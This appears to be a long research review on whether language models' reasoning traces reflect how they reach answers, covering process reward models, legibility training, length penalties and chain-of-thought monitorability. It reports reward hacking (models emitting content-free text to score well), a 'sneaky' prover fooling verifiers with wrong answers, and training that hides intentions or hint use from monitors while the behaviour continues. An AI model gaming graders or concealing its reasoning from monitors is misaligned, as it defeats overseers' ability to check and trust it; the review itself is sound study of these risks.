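Both sets of experiments show that a trace can improve a model's answers even when it doesn't accurately describe the problem, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the steps before it are correct. The experiments can't show how often this happens in large models, which learn what words and numbers mean from vast amounts of text before they learn to imitate traces.

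### When the content matters

Larger models can also learn from flawed examples. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 reasoning traces from QwQ. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7 to 66.3 per cent. It still reached 63.1 per cent when every example ended in a wrong answer, and 62.0 per cent when the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the digits with random ones. Putting the steps in random order removed the whole gain, leaving accuracy at 56.1 per cent.

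Li, Cao and colleagues go too far in concluding that the structure of a trace matters and its content does not. When they randomised all the digits in the training examples, accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent, far below the model's accuracy before training. The order of the steps is also part of an argument's content. This model could already do arithmetic, so it may have learned from the damaged examples when to check or reconsider, and then put the right numbers in its own traces. Flawed training examples therefore don't imply that the trained model's traces are meaningless.

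Results on answering questions from a text are mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models on traces that picked out either the right fact or a wrong one, always followed by the right answer. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9 per cent after training on wrong traces and 52.9 per cent after training on right ones. But on real search queries, it scored 20.3 per cent with wrong traces and 26.3 per cent with right ones.

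Bhambri and colleagues also found that most of their models performed best after training on R1's traces, though 100 human raters found these harder to follow than summaries, explanations or short traces generated by rules. The raters scored the rule-generated traces highest overall, but training on them produced the least accurate models.

The meaning of a trace matters most when a model needs the intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from example traces for tasks such as multiplication, with little effect on accuracy. The model could do without the surrounding words, but it needed the results, which the trace stored for later steps. This fits the finding that swapped traces were useless for long calculations in the word problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces worked better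 on unfamiliar mazes because those mazes had a different layout but did not require a longer computation.

*Beyond Semantics* also contains a result that favours meaningful traces. It repeats the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text. On mazes with long corridors, the model scored 99.3 per cent after training on correct traces, 76.6 per cent after training on swapped ones and 78.2 per cent after training without traces. Only correct traces improved its score, whereas swapped traces had greatly improved the small models' performance. The paper nevertheless describes the results as largely consistent with those from the small models.

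Accuracy after training is only indirect evidence of whether a model uses its own trace. The comparison of Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on R1's outputs came closer to testing this. In the trained versions, the timing of the internal answer did not consistently match the written steps any better.

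## Rewarding each step for being correct

Imitation training makes a model's traces resemble the examples it is trained on. In process supervision, a grader judges the steps that the model writes itself. Developers hoped this would correct a fault of outcome rewards, which reinforce a bad step whenever the answer happens to be right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model trained on final answers worked out that he used 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks, but someone checking each step would reject the last step.

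The rejected step may still have produced the answer, because 6 × 2 is the right calculation. Process supervision scores only whether a step is correct, so it can also reward a correct step that the model didn't use to reach its answer.

### How a step gets its label

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed people a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning that it contained false information or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

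*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The labellers knew the right answer but did not see a worked solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular method. They mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed.

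In both projects, the labels record whether a step looks right to a person who understands the problem. The annotators could not have known whether the model had used the step.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers had programs produce them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a method in which a model completes a partial solution several times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the program labels the partial solution as correct. Checking every step of a 16-step solution this way takes 16 rounds of completions. A binary search for the first error takes only about four, because it tests the middle step, keeps the half that contains the error, and repeats.

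Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this method measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is right. A model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. This is a particular problem when reasoning is merely performed, because if the completing model ignores a wrong line and gets the answer directly from the question, the program will label that line correct.

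Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained reward models on three kinds of label and tested how well they found the first wrong step in a solution. The score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. Training on human labels for 264,000 samples gave a score of 56.5, a language model's judgements of 860,000 samples gave 46.5, and labels based on completions of the same 860,000 samples gave 40.1. The order reversed when the reward models picked the best of eight solutions, though the differences were small (64.9 per cent of answers were right with human labels, 65.3 with the language model's judgements and 65.9 with completions). One reward model can therefore be slightly better than another at choosing right answers but much worse at finding wrong steps.

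### From labels to a score

A process reward model reads the question and the trace up to step $t$ and gives a probability $r_t$ that the step is correct. If the label $z_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[\,z_t \log r_t + (1 - z_t)\log(1 - r_t)\,\right]$$

If the model gives a step a 0.9 probability of being correct, this adds 0.11 to the loss when the step is correct and 2.30 when it is incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had their model predict the label as a single token after each step, so they could train it like any other language model.

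To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Another option is to use the lowest step score. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with five steps has a product of 0.77 and one with ten steps has a product of 0.60, but both have a minimum of 0.95. The product therefore counts slightly against long solutions. The choice made little difference, with 78.2 per cent of problems solved using the product and 77.6 per cent using the minimum.

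Neither method suits labels that come from completions, because each score already estimates the chance of success from that point onwards. Multiplying the scores would count the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better for models trained on such labels.

### Choosing among solutions

The simplest use of a process reward model leaves the original model unchanged. The original model generates many solutions to a problem, and the solution that the reward model scores highest is selected. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems with a version of GPT-4. Selecting with the process reward model gave a right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for an outcome reward model, which learns to predict only whether the final answer is right, and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer.

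The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. Step labels still gave better results. But the large process reward model supplied those labels, so this experiment shows the value of good step labels but doesn't test human labelling again.

They also argued that process supervision "is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning", because it encourages a model to follow a process that people endorse. Their experiments did not test this, because they never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores. Picking one of its solutions cannot change how it reaches its answers. Human endorsement is a good reason to expect that people can follow and check the steps, but a weaker reason to expect that the steps show how the model reached its answer. Uesato and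 colleagues had been more cautious. They noted that written traces do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, and that most of the reasoning happens in its activations.

Uesato and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions. For each step, the model wrote 96 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that the process reward model scored highest. They continued step by step until the model reached an answer, trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions, and then repeated the whole procedure. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step.

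| Training | How they chose a solution | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Most common answer | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
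| Imitation, then reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then reward from a process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Rewarding final answers gave nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more of those answers came with wrong steps. The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, because trace error depends heavily on how many raters must see the mistake. For the model trained on step scores, it is 0.5 per cent if both must see it and 7.1 per cent if one is enough.

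The outcome reward model reduced trace error about as much as the process reward model, although it was trained without labels for individual steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to learn to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Some correct answers still come with poor reasoning. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers received low scores for the process.

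### Step scores as a training reward

Reinforcement learning usually values a step by adding its own reward to those of the steps after it:

$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $V_t$ is the value of step $t$, averaged over the ways the trace might continue, $r_t$ is the step's score, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps. When the scores come from a process reward model, a model can raise the sum by writing more of whatever scores well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a solution with three general opening remarks followed by six working steps, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made the opening remarks more likely and the wrong steps less likely. Models trained this way learned to write the remarks without ever solving the problem.

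Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step rewards with their minimum, so that the worst reasoning step determines the value of everything up to it and later steps get no credit. This method performed as well as training on checked answers, with about 30 per cent as many training steps. Their best model also received some reward based on checked answers, which further reduced reward hacking.

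DeepSeek had by then listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, and others have had similar trouble. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports on several ways to divide traces into steps and score them, using a language model, rules or measures of uncertainty. None provided a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. A reward that made sense for linear algebra did not suit logical inference.

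Most recent methods combine step scores with a check on the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels, and a method for code that rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several other combinations. Some process reward models, including the one in *PRO-Step* (2026), now write a rationale before they judge a step. The *PRO-Step* model also checks whether retrieved documents support the step.

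Researchers have extended step-level rewards to science and medicine, as *BioPRM* (2026) describes, but still use them mostly for mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) identifies only two open process reward models trained exclusively on non-mathematical reasoning. Other work relies less on learned graders. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases step supervision on the proof checker Lean, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check individual steps, on the grounds that a model can game a learned grader of steps just as it can game a learned grader of answers.

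### Logic, consistency and style

A process reward model is trained on correctness labels, but it may learn features that merely tend to accompany correct steps. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question and had reward models score the solution alone. The scores hardly changed, and with 16 solutions to choose from, the models selected a correct answer 66.5 per cent of the time on average with the question and 66.1 per cent without it. They conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it solves the problem.

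This is less serious than it sounds, because solutions often restate the facts they need, and a grader can then check much of the work without the question. Changing the numbers in the question did alter the scores considerably, so the reward models were comparing the question with the solution when they had both.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, separated style from logic more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite solutions without changing the mathematics, and made other changes that should have lowered the score. The table gives the average change in score for two process reward models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

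| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The Qwen model seems to check reasoning partially, but it misses some serious faults, including solutions to a different problem. Tiwari and colleagues' description of such models as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers" fits it badly. A model that measured only fluency would ignore a fluent rephrasing, as this one did, but it would not deduct 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched.

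Style mattered more once a model was training against the scores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, rewarding it only with scores from a smaller Skywork model. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased its solutions, the score fell to 0.472, so 43 per cent of the gain depended on wording. Accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4 per cent, so the rest of the gain did not come mainly from correct reasoning either.

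When the Qwen model supplied the reward, the trained model soon wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which earned the maximum score because it contains no mistake. The test was harsh because the problems were far too hard for such a small model and no reward depended on the answer. It still shows that rewarding a model for avoiding errors can favour responses that make no claims that could be wrong.

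When a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, a grader can't detect the error from the answer alone. Zhang and colleagues found that every open process reward model they tested, apart from two of their own, located the error in fewer than half of these cases. Their best model located it in 58.1 per cent.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this leniency to the training data. In the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1 per cent of steps were correct, although only 14.2 per cent of solutions ended in a right answer. A reward model trained on such data can do well by accepting most steps. One Qwen model accepted 95 per cent of correct steps but caught only 31 per cent of wrong ones. Not every model has this bias. GenPRM caught 74 per cent of wrong steps but accepted only 52 per cent of correct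 ones.

Accepting wrong solutions does more lasting damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's solutions are right, and the reward model accepts all of these along with a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. However many solutions the model writes, the chance of picking a right one cannot rise above

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If 20 per cent of solutions are right and the reward model accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones, at most about 45 per cent of the accepted solutions will be right, however many attempts are made. If the model errs only by rejecting right solutions, more attempts will eventually produce a right one that it accepts. In reinforcement learning, rewarding wrong solutions makes their mistakes more common.

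### What a reward on text cannot see

Better labels and stricter graders could remedy much of this. But even a perfect judge of every step would not show whether the model used the steps. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the trace, $a$ the answer and $R$ the reward. The model's average reward on the question is

$$J = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \sum_{a} p(a \mid x, c)\, R(x, c, a)$$

If the model never writes a certain trace $c'$, then $p(c' \mid x)$ is zero, and the answer the model would have given after $c'$ has no effect on $J$. An experimenter who changes 315 to 325 in a multiplication is testing the model on such a trace. Two models that write the same traces and answers therefore earn the same reward, even if only one would change its answer after the edit.

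*CRoS* (2026) similarly notes that outcome rewards are equal for any two responses with the same answer, however their traces differ. Scoring the steps does separate good traces from bad ones, but any reward computed only from the text still gives identical traces the same score, even if different internal processes produced them. A reward that also used information from inside the model would not have this limit. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) proposes an attention-based reward model for this purpose.

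Some training could even make performed reasoning more convincing. To make their reward model stricter, Agrawal and colleagues taught it to reject steps that come too early, such as the root of a quadratic equation written before the simplifications that lead to it. This rule is sensible for judging a derivation, but a model that knew the root from the start could satisfy it by withholding the root until the expected steps were in place. Agrawal and colleagues did not test for this.

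Real models sometimes write wrong steps during training, and what they learn from traces with mistakes depends on the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes five steps and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If it calculates its answer from the steps, and any mistake spoils the result, it will be right $0.9^5$ of the time, or about 59 per cent. A second model writes the same steps but ignores them and answers from the question. If it already knows the answer 95 per cent of the time, it will be right more often.

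Suppose the reward is the share of steps that are correct, plus 1 for a right answer. Both models average 0.90 for their steps. The table compares this reward with a stricter one, which is 1 only if every step and the answer are right. The last column assumes that the second model has the right answer only 10 per cent of the time.

| Reward | Uses its steps | Ignores them, knows 95% of answers | Ignores them, knows 10% of answers |
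|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct steps, plus 1 for a right answer | 1.49 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 only if every step and the answer are right | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Under the more generous reward, a model that usually knows the answer gains by ignoring its trace, even though the grader judges every step perfectly. The strict reward removes that advantage because a right answer earns nothing after a wrong step. But it does little to encourage use of the trace, since a model that always knew the answer would earn 0.59 whether or not it used its steps.

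The illustration assumes that a model never corrects its own mistakes. A model that checked its steps and fixed the wrong ones could use its trace and still do well. Process supervision could also weaken the incentive to ignore the trace by making steps more accurate. If only one step in a hundred were wrong, the model that used its steps would be right about 95 per cent of the time, as often as the one that ignored them.

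The last column shows a limit to the argument. When a model cannot reach the answer without the steps, a version that ignores them earns much less under either reward. Rewarding correct steps then strengthens the process that produces the answer, because the model uses those steps to reach it. This is the best case for process supervision as a route to faithful reasoning, and it applies to the long calculations for which Korbak and colleagues expect a model to need its trace. It does not apply to easy questions, where a model can earn full reward for a derivation it did not need.

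### Dependence before and after training

There appears to be no published measurement of how often changing a trace changes the answer, before and after training that rewards steps for being correct. The nearest comparison uses outcome rewards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of task. Before and after training, they cut each trace at every token and measured how far the model's probability of giving its eventual answer differed from its probability with the whole trace:

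$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and JS measures how much the two probabilities differ and is zero when they match. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer after any part of the trace as after all of it.

The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better on tasks where the trace had little effect and did not let another model recover the answer. This supports the view that reward makes a model depend more on its steps mainly where it needs them. However, cutting a trace short can miss steps that serve as checks.

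Yu and colleagues' examples suggest what a reward for correct steps might add. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations and the point where two lines met. On problems about manipulating a matrix, its accuracy improved while its traces shrank to vague plans. A grader that required correct, complete steps could probably make the model write out the matrix operations, but nobody seems to have measured whether the model would then use them.

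*GRACE* (2026) compares models before and after training with a reward model that judges whether each step agrees with the text the model is supposed to reason from. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on task performance alone lowered its average rating for this agreement from 67.7 to 63.6, and adding the step reward improved both performance and the rating. Language models gave these ratings by reading the traces, so the result shows that the steps stuck more closely to their source but doesn't show whether they had more influence on the answer.

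Comparing finished models does not fill the gap. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On school mathematics, deletion changed 87.5 per cent of answers for OpenAI's o4-mini. It changed only 1.4 per cent for Kimi-K2.5, even though writing a trace raised that model's accuracy by 94 percentage points. They attribute the high rates for o4-mini and two DeepSeek models (32 and 70 billion parameters) to reinforcement learning on reasoning. But DeepSeek trained those two models to imitate R1's outputs, and it had not used a process reward model to train R1. A proper test would train copies of one model with and without the reward for correct steps, then edit the traces of both, on questions the original model could answer without a trace and on questions it could not.

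## Rewarding a trace for how it reads

Developers sometimes reward a trace for qualities other than correctness, such as being readable to users, costing less to generate, or containing nothing objectionable. Rewarding correct steps at least favours text that could lead to the answer, but a model can often earn a reward for style or length without changing how it reaches its answers. It may do so by leaving out what a reader most needs to know.

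### Training solutions to be easy to check

Training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before the training.

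Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. In its helpful role, the prover should convince the verifier with right answers, and in its sneaky role, with wrong ones. The next round's verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so it becomes harder to fool.

For each problem and role, the prover writes several solutions. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch, the reward is

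$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the verifier scores four solutions 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so $V'$ is 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the prover is in the helpful role and only the first and third answers are right, the rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The third solution gets the same reward as the two wrong ones because the verifier scored it below average.

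Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for right answers.

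Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. When the reward depended only on convincing the verifier, the prover ended up convincing it with wrong answers, and the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reasoned, and note that a solution can have either without the other. A clear proof helps someone check an answer even if the model found the answer some other way. The sneaky prover is a reminder of how far the two can differ. Its later solutions were mostly sound apart from one subtle flaw, and contractors caught fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the study may have had design faults. They used the same training to teach one model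 to write convincing derivations of both right and wrong answers, but did not test whether either kind of derivation had produced its answer.

They suggested having one model reason in any style and another turn its trace into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. A solver trained only for correct answers scored 57.0 per cent, and a translator that rewrote its solutions for a verifier kept the score at 56.9. A prover trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

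They call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which was true of 99.8 per cent. This is a much weaker standard than accurately describing the solver's reasoning, because a translator could replace the solver's method with an entirely different one and still pass. The translation is an explanation given afterwards, and it may be a good way to check the answer, but a reader has no reason to treat it as a record of how the solver found it.

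### Readability in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's language reward for R1 was much simpler. It measured the share of the trace's words that were in the target language. A trace of 1,000 words with 80 in another language scores 0.92, and a model can raise this score by translating those 80 words without changing its argument. Performance fell slightly with this reward, perhaps because switching languages had helped the model, or perhaps only because the extra term diverted training from getting answers right.

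Before this stage, DeepSeek trained R1 on conversational examples to make its traces readable, which may also have limited what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company trained R1-Zero without examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would have this effect. Even so, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, like R1-Zero and QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in its trace, then gave a perfectly coherent answer. A reward that counts words in the right language does not stop a model from combining them in ways that nobody can follow.

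DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for helpful and safe responses. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward model for safety, which DeepSeek trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, scored the trace as well. A model can earn the same safety score by reasoning differently or by no longer writing down the considerations that the reward model penalizes. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

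### When the trace and the answer pull apart

Some rewards on a trace seem harmless and others do not. A framework that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2026 tries to predict which is which before training starts. It splits the reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{output}} + R_{\text{trace}}$$

The first part depends only on the final output, so it favours whatever computation produces good outputs, while the second depends only on the text of the trace. The question is whether text that scores well can also describe the computation the output requires.

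In one of their test tasks, a coin starts, say, heads up, and the model has to work out which side is up after a long series of turns. The model writes down the coin's state after every turn and earns the output reward if the last state is right.

- The two rewards agree if the trace reward is for recording each state correctly. Text that scores well then contains the states that the model needs to reach the answer. The reward for correct steps usually belongs here.
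- They are independent if the trace reward is for writing in capital letters. "HEADS, TAILS, TAILS" is as useful a record as the same words in lower case.
- They conflict if a penalty on length leaves too little room to write the states out. The model still has to keep track of the coin, so it learns abbreviations that a reader can no longer interpret with confidence.

In experiments on this task and another involving computer code, conflicting rewards sharply reduced monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict what the model does. It stayed high under the other rewards. The conflicting rewards were also much harder to learn, which suggests that models tend strongly to write down what they are working out.

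The framework assumes that the model's traces are transparent to begin with and that the important computation happens in them. These assumptions are reasonable for a long series of coin turns, but not for a question the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. The classification also requires knowing what computation a good output needs, which nobody knows for most tasks outside mathematics and code.

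The most worrying conflict arises when a model earns its output reward by misbehaving. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising bad intentions in a trace can stop the model from stating them without stopping the misbehaviour. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the traces of their most advanced models, and to be very careful even with light pressure, because it would be hard to tell when a model had started hiding its intentions. If users need a presentable trace, a separate model can summarise or clean up the original, much as Kim and Lee's translator does.

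### How a reward on the output reaches the trace

Keeping graders away from the trace may not be enough to protect it. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (July 2025), lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues showed that penalising something in a model's output can also make it disappear from the trace, an effect they call feedback spillover.

One cause is that the same weights produce both texts. A model that learns to avoid a subject in its outputs may simply learn to avoid it everywhere. The other cause lies in how reinforcement learning assigns credit. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the trace and $o$ the output that follows it, training adjusts the model in the direction

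$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(o)\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + R(o)\,\nabla \log p(o \mid x, c)\,\right]$$

The reward $R(o)$ depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms. The first term makes a trace more probable if high-reward outputs tend to follow it. A trace that never raises a subject makes the output more likely to avoid it, so rewarding outputs that avoid the subject also reinforces that trace, even though no grader has read it.

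The same group later tested this in other settings. In one, a small Qwen model answered questions whose correct answers were random, so it could do well only by using a hint in the prompt. When the researchers penalised outputs that mentioned the hint, the model's traces mentioned it much less often, although the model still took its answers from the hint. In another, they penalised outputs that contained the expanded form of a polynomial's derivative, and that form disappeared from the traces too.

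The hint result is more troubling than the polynomial one. The hint still determined the answers, so a trace that omitted it was unfaithful. The model working on polynomials may just have switched to a method that did not need the expanded form, in which case its trace left nothing out. The researchers accepted this point when a reader raised it.

One remedy uses separate models for the trace and the output, so that the two share no weights. The other removes the output penalty from the first term of the formula, so that the penalty no longer affects the trace directly. Together the remedies worked fairly well on two tasks, but on the questions with hints the model's reward fell almost to zero.

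In a comment on the original note, the safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the model probably needed little or no reasoning to do what the researchers were looking for, and that they had trained it on only one task. The first point limits the result to cases where the model can do the task without the missing words, as with the easy hints in METR's study. Those cases still matter because the influences people most want a trace to reveal are often simple. Because of spillover, DeepSeek also could not be sure that showing its helpfulness grader only the summary would leave R1's reasoning unaffected.

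### Pressure to be brief

Long traces are slow and expensive, so many developers reward short ones. This shapes traces without favouring any particular content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of rewarding short traces on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit and rewards it if what remains contains the right answer. A response already within the limit is under no pressure to become shorter. L1 puts a target length $b$ in the prompt and penalises a response $y$ for missing it in either direction:

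$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\bigl|\,b - |y|\,\bigr|$$

The third method, a group length penalty, compares a response with others to the same problem. If $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, it calculates

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{|y| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

and adds a multiple of $\lambda$ to the reward for a right answer. With lengths between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, a right answer of 1,500 tokens has a $\lambda$ of 0.25. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short.

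Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They measured faithfulness as Mayne and colleagues do, by how much a trace helps another model predict decisions on similar cases. This gain fell reliably in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo 3 7B, L1 shortened the traces by about 70 per cent and lowered the gain from 38.4 per cent to around 21. But the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65 per cent while the gain rose from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent, so brevity alone did not cause the losses.

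Most of the losses occurred because models answered the same question less consistently. Before the extra training, Olmo based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose. It predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99 per cent of the others. After training with a medium length target, it predicted diabetes in 91 per cent of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor. The gain on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

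A trace that names glucose is clearly a worse guide to such a model, but it may be no less faithful, in the sense of describing and driving a particular answer. A model could follow its trace closely on every attempt and still give different answers because the traces themselves differ. Editing the traces would help distinguish this from a case where the text had lost its influence on the answer.

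Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models cues that might sway them, then asked another model to detect the influence by reading the trace. When the cue was the user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on a scale from 0 to 1, even with traces up to 70 per cent shorter. Even a short trace has room for the one sentence needed to acknowledge a user's politics. When the cue was what most doctors or colleagues thought, most scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was the shortest L1 target, where scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models.

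The heavily shortened traces failed in different ways in the two models. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among its responses that gave the cued answer, the share the monitor classified as ignoring the cue rose from 6 to 40 per cent. Qwen3-4B tended to still mention the cue but present it as agreeing with a medical argument instead of as the reason for the answer. The share of such cases rose from 11 to 37 per cent.

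Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues note, confirmed this on toy tasks. The newer results suggest that the conflict becomes serious only under heavy compression. The amount by which training shortened a model's traces predicted the damage better than their final length did. With the shortest target, Olmo wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 for monitorability against Qwen's 0.83. All of this comes from fairly small models trained on mathematics, and none of the tests involved agents working on long tasks.

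### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

A developer needs a measurement it can repeat across models to notice when training has damaged their traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some change the prompt and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed, as hint tests do. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. In a third group, the monitor predicts something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

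The score, called g-mean², is essentially the share of relevant cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of relevant cases and 20 per cent of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

In nearly every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final output. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. These are only two runs, and OpenAI acknowledges that much more training could have a different effect.

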